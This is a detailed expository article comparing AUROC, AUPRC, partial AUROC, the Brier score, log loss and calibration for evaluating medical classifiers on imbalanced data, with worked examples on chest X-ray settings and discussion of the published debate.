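*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) responds to Saito and Rehmsmeier. It argues that the ROC curve loses no information about precision, because anyone who knows the prevalence can compute the precision at each point on the curve. In the paper's simulations, making positives rarer left AUROC unchanged as long as the scores within each class kept the same distribution.

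Cook and Ramadas (2020) warn in *When to consult precision-recall curves* that rare outcomes can push ROC curves outward and make predictors harder to compare. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to how the simulation defined positives, as cases in the top few percent of an underlying scale. Lowering that percentage made the positives more extreme and therefore easier to recognise, which raised AUROC.

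Easy negatives have a similar effect. If a hospital added 900 obviously healthy patients to the test of models C and D, and both models ranked all of them last, C's AUROC would rise from 0.755 to 0.976 and D's from 0.908 to 0.991. Neither model's average precision would change. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added low-scoring negatives to real data on antibodies. They regard the higher AUROC as a correct description of an easier problem, and it is. But a developer can also pad a test set with easy normals to raise AUROC without improving the model, and this would not raise average precision.

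### Which mistakes each measure rewards fixing

The most direct attack on the claim that AUPRC suits imbalanced data comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They first write the two measures in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn, note the false-positive rate (FPR) there, and average over the positives:

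AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of cases flagged)

The factor in front is the same for every classifier on a given dataset. The measures differ because AUPRC divides by the share of cases flagged, which makes a false positive count for more when the classifier has flagged few cases.

Models C and D show how strong this weighting is. C ranks 48 negatives above its second positive, and D ranks nine above each of its positives. AUROC divides both counts by the 98 negatives, giving 0.49 and 0.09. AUPRC in effect divides them by the number of patients ranked at or above the positive, giving 48/50 = 0.96 for C's second positive and 9/10 = 0.90 for D's first. Nine false positives at the top of the list therefore lower a positive's contribution to AUPRC almost as much as 48 spread over the upper half.

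McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance should not decide the choice between the two measures. The formula supports this conclusion, but prevalence still affects how far the two measures diverge. If a classifier has found half of the positives with no false positives, then at a prevalence of 50% it has flagged a quarter of all cases, and the next false positive gets a weight of about 4. At a prevalence of 2%, it has flagged 1% of all cases, and the weight is about 100. In the ovarian tumour study by Van Calster and colleagues, where 49% of the tumours were malignant, AUROC was 0.91 and AUPRC was 0.89.

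Their second theorem is about fixing mistakes in a ranking, where a mistake is a negative ranked immediately above a positive and the fix is to swap the two. Each swap raises AUROC by the same amount, one divided by the number of positive-negative pairs. They state that a swap higher up the ranking always raises AUPRC more. On the X-rays, fixing a mistake near setting B would raise average precision about 19 times as much as fixing one near setting A.

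"Always" is too strong for average precision. Swapping the cases at ranks k and k + 1 raises it by

(1/P) × (number of positives in the top k after the swap) / (k × (k + 1))

so the gain also depends on how many positives lie above. Take a ranking of 10 negatives, then 10 positives, one negative and one positive. The upper mistake, at ranks 10 and 11, is worth 1/110 before the division by P. The lower one, at ranks 21 and 22, is worth 11/462, more than twice as much. The theorem's ordering does hold whenever precision falls steadily down the list, which is the usual pattern, so the practical lesson survives.

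Ranking cases by true risk maximizes both AUROC and AUPRC. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that AUPRC is maximized by ranking cases by how much more likely their data are with the finding than without it, which gives the same order as true risk. At any given sensitivity, this ranking produces the fewest false positives, so its precision is the highest at every point of the curve. The same reasoning applies to AUROC. Both measures are therefore proper, but not strictly proper, because any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order leaves both areas unchanged.

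AUROC and AUPRC can rank C and D differently only because the two ROC curves cross. If one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, both areas favour it. Crossing is common. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier whose ROC curve was highest throughout.

### Groups with different prevalence

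McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can be unfair when a single model scores two groups of patients and the finding is much rarer in one of them. Their third theorem assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the group where the finding is rarer. As the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the mistake whose correction would increase AUPRC the most involves two patients from the other group. This happens because a calibrated model gives almost nobody in the low-prevalence group a high score, and correcting mistakes among high scores increases AUPRC more than correcting mistakes among low scores.

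The theorem assumes perfect calibration, a demanding assumption that McDermott and colleagues list among its largest weaknesses. It also describes a limiting case, so it gives no prevalence at which the effect becomes serious.

They therefore ran a synthetic test with two groups of equal size, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, a procedure ran for 50 steps, each time fixing the single mistake that most improved the chosen measure. In a second, more realistic version, it generated 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking at each of 25 steps and kept the best. Optimizing AUROC improved both groups about equally, whereas optimizing AUPRC favored the high-prevalence group and, in the second version, worsened ranking within the low-prevalence group. However, the second version had only 100 patients in each group, so the low-prevalence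 group contained about one positive, and even with 20 repetitions the test gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a hospital.

McDermott and colleagues ran the real-data test on four public datasets often used in fairness research, including one of hospital records, with sex and race as the groups. They trained many models on each dataset and checked whether high overall AUPRC was more strongly associated than high overall AUROC with better ranking for the higher-prevalence group. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, AUPRC mildly favoured the higher-prevalence group. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the gap in prevalence. This fits the theorem, but none of the datasets had a gap as wide as the fivefold one in the synthetic test.

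AUROC also weights groups unequally. In two equally large groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, about 41% of all positive-negative pairs lie within the first group and only 8.5% within the second, because the first has more positives. A developer concerned about a particular group should compute its results separately, whether the paper leads with AUROC or AUPRC.

### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The most frequently cited source, used 144 times, is a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which says that ROC curves can look overly optimistic when the classes are very unequal. That paper compares the curves but does not say that one area under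 the curve should replace the other.

Such a count shows that many authors repeated the claim carelessly, but that is not evidence that the claim is false. Its falsity has to be shown mathematically.

Later papers disagree on whether rarity is a reason to prefer AUPRC. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses AUPRC to choose among its classifiers because many abnormalities are rare, which is the reasoning McDermott and colleagues reject. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet), accepts their conclusion that neither AUROC nor AUPRC is preferable in general. It adds that neither measure shows how much work the false positives would cause.

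### The error costs inside AUROC

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a classifier will be used, because it gives every correction equal weight. Hand had disputed this neutrality fifteen years earlier.

The argument starts from the cost of errors. If someone fixes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, one threshold gives the lowest total cost. Someone unsure of the costs could average that lowest cost over a range of plausible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, with weights that come from the classifier's own scores. A cost ratio gets a large weight if many patients have scores near the threshold that suits it. Flores and colleagues write the result, for calibrated scores, as

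AUROC = 1 − (average lowest cost) / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

where the average runs over all patients and each patient's predicted risk serves once as the threshold.

For example, if the three-score X-ray classifier's scores are calibrated, the 218 highest-scoring X-rays have a risk of 55%, the next 942 have 6.4%, and the remaining 8,840 have 0.23%.

| Predicted risk used as threshold | Weight in AUROC | False positives accepted per true positive |
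|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| 6.4% | 9.4% | 14.7 |
| 0.23% | 88.4% | 441 |

Averaging the lowest costs with these weights gives back exactly 0.926. So 88% of the weight goes to an exchange rate of 441 false positives for each true positive, which few clinicians would accept if being flagged led to anything unpleasant for the patient. The weights depend on the classifier. For the previous section's classifier, which put 500 patients at 30% and the other 9,500 at about 0.5%, 95% of the weight would go to a rate of 190 false positives for each true positive. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

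As a replacement, Hand proposed the H measure, which averages over one fixed distribution of cost ratios. The original default gave most weight to equal costs. For heavily unbalanced data, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) changed the default to a distribution that peaks where the costs are inversely proportional to the class sizes. At that peak, a miss on the X-rays counts as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The H measure applies the same costs to all classifiers, but this default sets them from the prevalence, as balanced accuracy does.

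Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold for how they divide the loss between the two errors. If they instead use a randomly chosen case's score as the threshold, and every such division is equally likely, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises. Neither choice depends on the classifier's weights in Hand's sense, so the incoherence goes away.

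Flach and colleagues' defence of AUROC as a coherent measure makes the odd assumption that users set thresholds without regard to costs. At 2% prevalence, their formula gives an expected cost of 0.500 for random ranking and 0.480 for perfect ranking, because a badly chosen threshold wastes nearly all the benefit of a good ranking. Their defence therefore doesn't make AUROC a good guide to clinical cost. Hand's criticism applies only when AUROC is used to summarize how well decisions will turn out, and doesn't affect its interpretation as the probability that a positive case ranks above a negative one.

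### Objections to AUPRC and to partial AUROC

Van Calster and colleagues interpret AUROC in that limited way. They recommend it as the measure of discrimination and see no grounds for calling it misleading when positives are rare. In their view, AUPRC is lower than AUROC because it measures something else, so the difference is not a sign that AUROC is inflated. They also warn that no AUROC value, at any prevalence, can show that a model is useful.

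Their objections to AUPRC are that it leaves out true negatives, varies with prevalence and has no clear interpretation. The first matters less on a fixed test set, as with F1. Average precision does have an interpretation of a sort, as the expected share of positives among everyone ranked at or above a randomly chosen positive, but no clinical decision works that way. The better objection is that AUPRC mixes discrimination with an unstated preference about errors.

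Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the averaging itself. The area under the curve takes an ordinary average of precisions, not a harmonic mean like F1, and they show that it can favour a model with a lower expected F1. Their alternative rescales both axes so that the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1. Precision becomes

Precision gain = 1 − [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × (false positives / true positives)

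On this scale, setting A has 0.89 and setting B has 0.98, which are much closer together than 15.5% and 55%. The area under the new curve corresponds to a rescaled expected F1, so it is an improvement only for someone who wants to use F1.

Partial AUROC, another compromise, measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as false-positive rates up to 10%. Richardson and colleagues recommend it for people who care mainly about the top of the ranking. In their antibody example, a sophisticated model beat a simple one by 0.02 on the full AUROC (0.89 to 0.87) but by 0.07 on the partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10%. Unlike AUPRC, partial AUROC stays the same when negatives of the same kind become more numerous.

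The result depends heavily on the limit chosen for the false positive rate. With a limit of 10%, model C covers half of the available area and model D only 8%. With a limit of 20%, C still covers half and D covers 54%. Their ranking reverses at a limit of about 18%, and the method provides no basis for choosing a limit above or below that. A limit of 10% is also less strict than it sounds for a rare finding. On the X-rays, it allows 980 false positives for 200 positives, so the area includes the whole curve up to setting A.

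Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROC for a related reason. A rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" implies a threshold that depends on the specificity and the prevalence, and meeting it might mean far more false positives than anyone would accept. They see no basis for partial AUROC in decision theory, and it lacks the simple pairwise interpretation of the full AUROC.

### When each one fits

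AUROC fits well when a program only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays and they will read all of them anyway. The relevant outcome is then how long the positive X-rays wait, and AUROC depends only on their average rank. In the example of 100 patients, that average is 25.5 for model C and 10.5 for model D, so D is better if each position in the queue adds the same delay. If the first hour matters far more than later ones, as it might for a collapsed lung, average rank is the wrong summary and C may be preferable.

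It also suits a department that will read only part of the queue but can't predict how much. If every stopping point is equally likely, the average share of positives that the readers reach is

prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC

as Hand notes in passing. The three-score classifier's AUROC of 0.926 gives 92%. Flores and colleagues likewise assign both areas to decisions with a quota, such as a limited number of intensive-care beds, when its size is uncertain. If the quota is known, the share of positives found within it answers the question directly. Most diagnostic decisions have no quota, because treating one patient does not prevent the treatment of another, and then neither area matches the decision.

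AUPRC is a reasonable choice when only the top few cases will get attention and a false positive is expensive. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for costly drug tests. They advise against AUPRC for cancer screening, where the threshold will be low and the important mistakes are among positives with low scores. AUROC gives those mistakes no extra weight, but it does not discount them as AUPRC does. McDermott and colleagues also advise against AUPRC when a scarce resource has to be shared fairly among groups.

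When a program locates lesions, researchers can't calculate specificity or draw an ordinary ROC curve for lesions, because they can't count true negatives. The program may draw a box around each suspected nodule, and an X-ray may contain none, one or several. Researchers can count the nodules it marks, the nodules it misses and the marks that contain no nodule, but an image has no definite number of places where the program rightly drew nothing. Precision and recall need only the three available counts, so average precision can still be computed and is a common choice for this task. An alternative is to plot the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image, which makes it easier for a radiologist to see how many false marks to expect.

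Both methods depend on how closely a mark must match a lesion to count as a hit, and a looser rule gives the same program a higher score. If the question is only whether a patient has a nodule, each X-ray can take the score of its most suspicious mark. True negatives can then be counted and AUROC calculated, but a program could get full credit for a patient after marking the wrong spot.

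## The Brier score

The Brier score compares the predicted risks themselves with what happened, so dividing every risk by 100 changes it but leaves AUROC and AUPRC the same. Lower scores are better. If the three-score X-ray classifier reports its calibrated risks of 55%, 6.4% and 0.23%, its Brier score is 0.0130. Dividing those risks by 100 raises the score to 0.0199. That is slightly worse than the score for ignoring the X-rays and giving everyone a risk of 2%, even though 0.0199 looks close to 0.0130. Most of the difficulty with using the Brier score for rare findings comes from interpreting such small numbers.

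### Brier's formula and why true risks score best

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from playing the scoring system. Under many scoring schemes, a forecaster could do better by hedging than by reporting an honest opinion. Brier's formula covers n occasions, on each of which one of r kinds of weather occurs:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

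Here fᵢⱼ is the forecast probability of weather j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that weather occurred and 0 if it did not. With only two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, every squared error enters the sum twice, so P runs from 0 to 2. Medical papers usually count only the outcome of interest, which halves the score:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the predicted risk for patient i and yᵢ is 1 or 0. Both scales are still in use, and scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*, a function in a popular machine learning library, has a setting called "scale_by_half" for choosing between them.

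The proof that true risks score best takes one line of algebra. If a patient's true risk is p and the classifier predicts x, the squared error is (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and (x − p)² is zero only when x equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A prediction that is off by e adds e² to the expected score, whether it is too high or too low and whatever the true risk. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of one point adds 0.0001.

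Overconfidence worsens the expected Brier score. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tried to improve his score by forecasting only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". If an X-ray has a 55% chance of showing the finding, reporting 55% gives an expected score of 0.2475, while reporting 100% gives 0.45.

Van Calster and colleagues saw the practical benefit of a proper measure when they recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which had been underestimating risk. The Brier score and every other strictly proper measure improved. Most of the improper summary measures of classification got markedly worse, even though the risks were now closer to the truth.

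### The baseline and the scaled Brier score

A classifier with no information about individual patients gets its best Brier score by predicting the prevalence for everyone. Brier worked out this case for ten forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. On the original scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on today's scale), and the actual forecaster scored 0.19.

Predicting the prevalence p for every patient gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). This baseline is 0.25 when half the patients have the finding, 0.09 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.0196 at 2%. (The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues misprints the value for a prevalence of 1% as 0.09. The correct value is 0.0099.) A Brier score of 0.02 would be excellent for a common condition, but on the 10,000 X-rays a model can achieve it without using any medical information.

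The scaled Brier score makes the comparison explicit:

Scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]

The Brier skill score is 0 for the baseline, which is the constant prediction, and 1 for a classifier that gives every positive a risk of 1 and every negative a risk of 0. It is negative for anything worse than the baseline. Brier's rain forecaster gets 0.55. The three-score classifier gets 0.34, which falls to −0.01 when its risks are divided by 100.

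Van Calster and colleagues treat the scaled score as another name for the Brier skill score, which meteorologists use, whereas Hoessly describes the two as related but mathematically distinct. Van Calster and colleagues also list the scaled version as strictly proper, while *Visualising and quantifying the usefulness of new predictors stratified by outcome class* describes the skill score as only asymptotically proper, meaning that it becomes proper as the sample grows. The second description is more accurate when the baseline comes from the test set itself. A test set that happens to contain few positives has a small baseline, so errors on it count for more, and this slightly rewards predictions below the true risk. With 10,000 patients who all have a true risk of 2%, the best constant prediction is about 1.99%, a difference too small to matter. On a single test set, the baseline is the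 same for every model, so the scaled and unscaled scores rank models identically.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A bad Brier score can mean that the predicted risks are wrong, or that they are right but hardly differ between patients. Murphy's decomposition, from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), separates the two. It puts all patients with the same predicted risk into one group. If group k contains nₖ of the n patients, has a predicted risk of fₖ and turns out to have the finding at a rate of oₖ, then

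Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − p)² + p(1 − p)

where p is now the prevalence in the whole set. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, and despite its name, lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' actual rates lie from the prevalence. A classifier that separates high-risk from low-risk patients has a high resolution, which lowers the score. The third term, uncertainty, is the baseline again and does not depend on the classifier.

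Settings A and B show how much the first term can matter. Suppose a hospital sees only the flag, not the score behind it. A reader who takes the flag literally assigns a predicted risk of 1 to flagged patients and 0 to unflagged patients. A better-informed reader would use the rate of the finding in each group, which is 15.5% for flagged patients and 0.23% for unflagged patients at A, and 55.0% and 0.82% at B.

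| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, flags read as 0 and 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0178 |
| Reliability | 0.0828 | 0.0045 |
| Resolution | 0.0024 | 0.0063 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score, flags read as calibrated risks | 0.0172 | 0.0133 |
| Scaled Brier score, flags read as 0 and 1 | −4.10 | 0.09 |
| Scaled Brier score, flags read as calibrated risks | 0.12 | 0.32 |

When the flags stand for 0 and 1, every squared error is 0 or 1, so the Brier score is the share of cases that the program gets wrong. At A, that is 1,000 in 10,000, or 0.100. The reliability term accounts for 0.083 of this, because 1,160 patients get a predicted risk of 100% and only 15.5% of them have the finding. Replacing the 0 and 1 with the observed rates removes this term and lowers the score to 0.017, although every X-ray stays in the same group.

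The remaining term is resolution, which is more than twice as high for B as for A. For a classifier with two outputs, resolution divided by uncertainty equals the square of the Matthews coefficient (0.350² = 0.12 for A and 0.566² = 0.32 for B). So the calibrated Brier score and the Matthews coefficient must rank two such settings in the same order, as long as the Matthews coefficients are positive. Both settings do worse than the three-score classifier they come from, which has a Brier score of 0.0130, because a single flag discards some of the information in the scores.

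Brier saw the need for something like resolution in 1950. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, the probabilities were related to how often it rained but needed adjusting. Brier pointed out that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses probabilities near 0 and 1. Every strictly proper score for yes-or-no outcomes can be split in the same way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to outcomes with more than two categories.

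The decomposition is harder to apply to real classifiers, which may give almost every patient a different score. Stephenson (2008) points out that the formula assumes groups of identical predictions, but that researchers commonly sort the predictions into bins first. Binning can hide resolution. If one bin holds both the 218 patients at 55% and the 942 at 6.4%, their average predicted risk is 15.5%, which matches the observed rate, so reliability is still zero. But the three terms now add up to 0.0172, although the Brier score of the predictions is 0.0130. The difference of 0.0042 is the resolution lost by treating the two groups as one.

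Using no bins is worse. If all 10,000 X-rays have different scores, each group contains one patient, and its observed rate is 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score, as if recalibration could reduce the score to zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows more generally that the decomposition computed on a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. More of the apparent miscalibration is due to chance when groups are smaller, and at a prevalence of 2% even a group of 500 patients may contain only a handful of positives.

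### Five misconceptions

Hoessly identifies five common misreadings of the Brier score and uses simulations to show why they are wrong. Each simulated patient has a known true risk, and a random draw based on that risk decides the outcome. Hoessly took some of the true risks from simple mathematical distributions and others from logistic regression models of smoking and osteoporosis (brittle bones), fitted to a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. Hoessly repeated each simulation 5,000 times with 300 or 1,000 patients.

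**Even a model that predicts every patient's true risk usually scores above zero.** With the true risks as predictions, the median Brier score was 0.168 for smoking and 0.054 for osteoporosis, and no model could expect to do better on those patients. A model scores zero only if it predicts 0 or 1 for every patient and is always right. For most medical outcomes, a score of zero suggests a mistake in the data or the code.

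**A lower Brier score generally indicates a better model only when the models are tested on the same patients.** Even then, chance can affect the ranking. Scores from different sets of patients aren't comparable in this way, because the patients' true risks often affect the score more than the prediction errors do. Predicting 20% for a patient whose true risk is 10% adds 0.01 to the expected score. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the prediction is right both times, the expected score rises by 0.07. Adding ten percentage points to every predicted osteoporosis risk more than doubled the average prediction, but the median score was 0.064, far below the 0.168 for smoking predictions that matched the true risks.

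Likewise, if a second hospital had a prevalence of 0.5% on its X-rays, giving every patient a risk of 0.5% would score 0.0050, less than half the score of the three-score classifier at the first hospital. Scores can also differ between populations with the same prevalence. Hoessly describes three populations in which half the patients have the outcome and every prediction equals the patient's true risk. The expected score is 0.25 if everyone's risk is 50%, about 0.17 if the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and zero if every risk is either 0 or 100%.

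**A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration.** Hoessly compared two models on evenly spread risks. One overstated every risk by ten percentage points, and the other was ten points too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the first model's average prediction was 9.5 points above the actual rate, while the second was right on average. A doctor would want to know which model a hospital had bought, but couldn't tell from the Brier score.

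This misconception is more dangerous when prevalence is low. Giving all 10,000 patients a risk of 2% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0196. Treating the flags at setting B as risks of 0 and 1 scores 0.0178, which is better, although it means telling 218 people that they certainly have the finding when only 120 do. The flags score better because their better ranking of patients outweighs their miscalibration. Checking calibration requires a separate tool, such as a plot of observed rates against predicted risks.

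**A score close to the baseline doesn't mean that a model is useless.** Even perfect predictions of osteoporosis risk beat the baseline by a median of only 0.01. The baseline at 7% prevalence is 0.065, so their scaled score was about 0.17. In general, the highest expected scaled score is the variance of the true risks divided by p(1 − p). If the 10,000 patients have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 4%, a model that predicts every risk correctly has a scaled score of about 0.007. In the earlier example, where 500 patients have a risk of 30% and the rest about 0.5%, a model that does the same has a scaled score of 0.21. Both models are perfect, so scaled scores can't be compared between populations either, and Hoessly advises against it.

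Reasonable predictions, even the true risks themselves, can score worse than the baseline by chance. In samples of 300, the true risks did so in 1.9% of the osteoporosis simulations and in 6.0% of those with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 20%.

Hoessly thinks the last two misconceptions matter mainly in small samples and so are probably rarer in practice. One review found a median sample size of 1,250 in studies of clinical prediction models. That is less reassuring for a rare finding, because at a prevalence of 2%, 1,250 X-rays contain about 25 positives and 300 contain about six. The osteoporosis result doesn't depend on a small sample, since the median advantage over the baseline was 0.011 with 1,000 patients. Even samples of 10,000 X-rays vary. If the true prevalence is 2%, most will have between 173 and 227 positives, which puts the baseline between 0.0170 and 0.0222.

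Hoessly recommends comparing models only on the same patients, reporting the baseline next to the score, and giving a bootstrap confidence interval, calculated by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. The Brier score also needs to be reported with measures of calibration, discrimination and clinical usefulness. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also describes the ordinary Brier score as insufficient for assessing clinical usefulness.

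### Log loss and the difference between 0.1% and 2%

An error of e in a predicted risk always adds e² to the expected Brier score, so mistakes among small risks barely change it. Hoessly discusses a patient with a true risk of 10%. A model that predicts 0% has an expected score of 0.1000, and one that predicts 25% has 0.1125. The model that rules the event out therefore gets the better (lower) score, although many people would prefer the other one.

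Log loss, the main alternative, does too. It is also strictly proper, and developers commonly use it to train logistic regression models and neural networks. The loss for one patient is −ln(x) if the finding is present and −ln(1 − x) if it is absent, where x is the predicted risk. A wrong prediction raises the expected loss by

p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − x)]

which depends on the ratio between the true and predicted risks as well as on the gap. For the patient with a 10% risk, predicting 25% adds 0.072, and predicting 0% adds an infinite amount.

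For a true risk of 2%, predictions of 0.1% and 3.9% are both off by 1.9 points.

| Prediction for a true risk of 2% | Added Brier score | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 3.9% | 0.00036 | 0.006 |

When the true risk is 2%, predicting 0.1% understates it twentyfold, while predicting 3.9% roughly doubles it. Either error adds 0.00036 to the expected Brier score, which is under 2% of the Brier score from predicting 2% for everyone. The first error adds seven times as much to the expected log loss as the second, and this increase is large relative to the log loss of 0.098 from predicting 2% for everyone.

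The choice between the Brier score and log loss can change how settings A and B compare. With the flags read as calibrated risks, log loss is 0.0642 at A and 0.0614 at B. Dividing by the baseline and subtracting from 1, as for the scaled Brier score, gives McFadden's R-squared, which is nearly equal at the two settings (0.34 at A and 0.37 at B). The scaled Brier scores were much further apart, at 0.12 and 0.32, because B picks out a small group with a 55% risk, which greatly improves its Brier score. A does better among unflagged patients, whose risk is 0.23%, compared with 0.82% at B. This difference of 0.6 percentage points has little effect on the Brier score once squared, but it matters more for log loss because it is more than a threefold difference in risk.

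However, log loss is not always better for rare findings. If a patient's true risk is 2%, whether it is worse to predict 0.1% or 3.9% depends on the decision threshold. If doctors treat at 1%, the lower prediction leaves the patient without treatment they should have, while the higher one does no harm. If doctors treat at 3%, the higher prediction leads to unnecessary treatment, and the lower one does no harm. Log loss penalizes the lower prediction more in both cases, so, like the Brier score, it weights errors in a way that wasn't chosen to suit the clinic.

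Log loss also works badly for predictions of exactly 0 or 1. One positive with a predicted risk of 0 makes the log loss infinite for the whole test set, however good the other 9,999 predictions are. Software can avoid this by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but then the result depends on the number chosen. If the flags at setting A are read as 0 and 1, log loss is 1.38 when the software uses one in a million and 3.45 when it uses 10⁻¹⁵. The Brier score is 0.100 in both cases. A single patient can't add more than 1/n to the Brier score, which makes it easier to use for classifiers that output extreme scores.

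### A separate Brier score for the positives

The overall Brier score is a weighted average of two parts:

Brier score = prevalence × (score among positives) + (1 − prevalence) × (score among negatives)

At a prevalence of 2%, positive cases get 2% of the weight in the Brier score. Some researchers therefore report separate scores for positive and negative cases, called stratified or class-specific Brier scores.

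Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, gave a reason for doing so. They found that classifiers trained on data with few positives systematically underestimated the probabilities for the positives, even when overall calibration looked good. Their remedy was to train many classifiers on random samples with equal numbers of positives and negatives, calibrate them on those samples and average the results. According to *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, this lowered the Brier score among positives without sacrificing the overall score. In that paper's experiments, methods that rebalanced the data also did better on the minority class, but the paper's own method, which does not rebalance the data, did better on the majority class.

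With calibrated risks, the typical positive at either setting has a predicted risk far from 1, which is hard to guess from the overall Brier scores of 0.0172 at A and 0.0133 at B. Scored separately, the 200 positives have a Brier score of 0.74 at A and 0.51 at B, compared with 0.96 for predicting 2% for everyone. Among the negatives, all three scores are below 0.004.

A high Brier score among patients with the finding doesn't show that their predicted risks were too low. If all 10,000 patients have a true risk of 2%, the correct prediction for each of the 200 who turn out to have the finding is 2%, which unavoidably gives them a score of 0.96. Calibration compares predicted risks with outcomes among patients who received the same prediction. If patients are selected by outcome instead, correct risks will always look too low for those with the finding, unless the classifier perfectly separates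 them from those without it.

This led to a wrong conclusion in a Norwegian study of cervical screening. In *Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification*, Langberg, Nygård and colleagues (2022) tested six models on 50,000 screening histories. More than 85% of the results in the registry were normal and fewer than 5% were high-grade, meaning they called for immediate action to prevent cancer. Brier scores ranged from 0.022 to 0.083 for normal results and from 0.700 to 0.863 for high-grade ones. Langberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were strongly biased towards predicting normal results.

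The models may have been worse at predicting high-grade results than normal ones, but the difference in Brier scores doesn't establish it. Someone who gave every woman an 85% chance of a normal result and a 5% chance of a high-grade one would score about 0.02 on the normal results and 0.90 on the high-grade ones. That gap is wider than the models' gap, even though the probabilities would be roughly right on average. The model with the best score on high-grade results (0.700) also had the worst on normal results (0.083), so its advantage may partly come from predicting higher risks for everyone.

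The Brier score among positives is improper on its own, just as sensitivity is, because predicting a risk of 1 for every patient brings it to zero. In a less extreme case, setting A's flags, read as risks of 0 and 1, score 0.10 among positives, while the calibrated risks for the same two groups score 0.74. Anyone who looked only at the positives would choose the flags, which assign a risk of 1 to 980 people without the finding.

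Averaging the two parts with equal weight also fails because each positive then counts 49 times as much as each negative, as with balanced accuracy on the X-rays. The best prediction then has 49 times the true odds, so it is 50% for a patient whose true risk is 2% and 84% for one whose true risk is 10%. The true risk is the best prediction only when the two parts are weighted by the shares of positives and negatives in the data.

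## Calibration when most predicted risks are low

The Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, so a doctor must check calibration separately to know whether to take a predicted risk of 2% at face value. Poor calibration can change the treatment of many patients. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, had almost the same AUROC in 2 million patients in the United Kingdom (0.771 and 0.776). At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Calibration* to show that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than one with a slightly higher AUROC.

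### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What has to hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the prevalence | Observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept |
| Weak | The risks are also neither too spread out nor too bunched together | Calibration slope |
| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of x, a share x have the finding | Calibration plot |
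| Strong | The same is true for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses | Subgroup plots, as a partial check |

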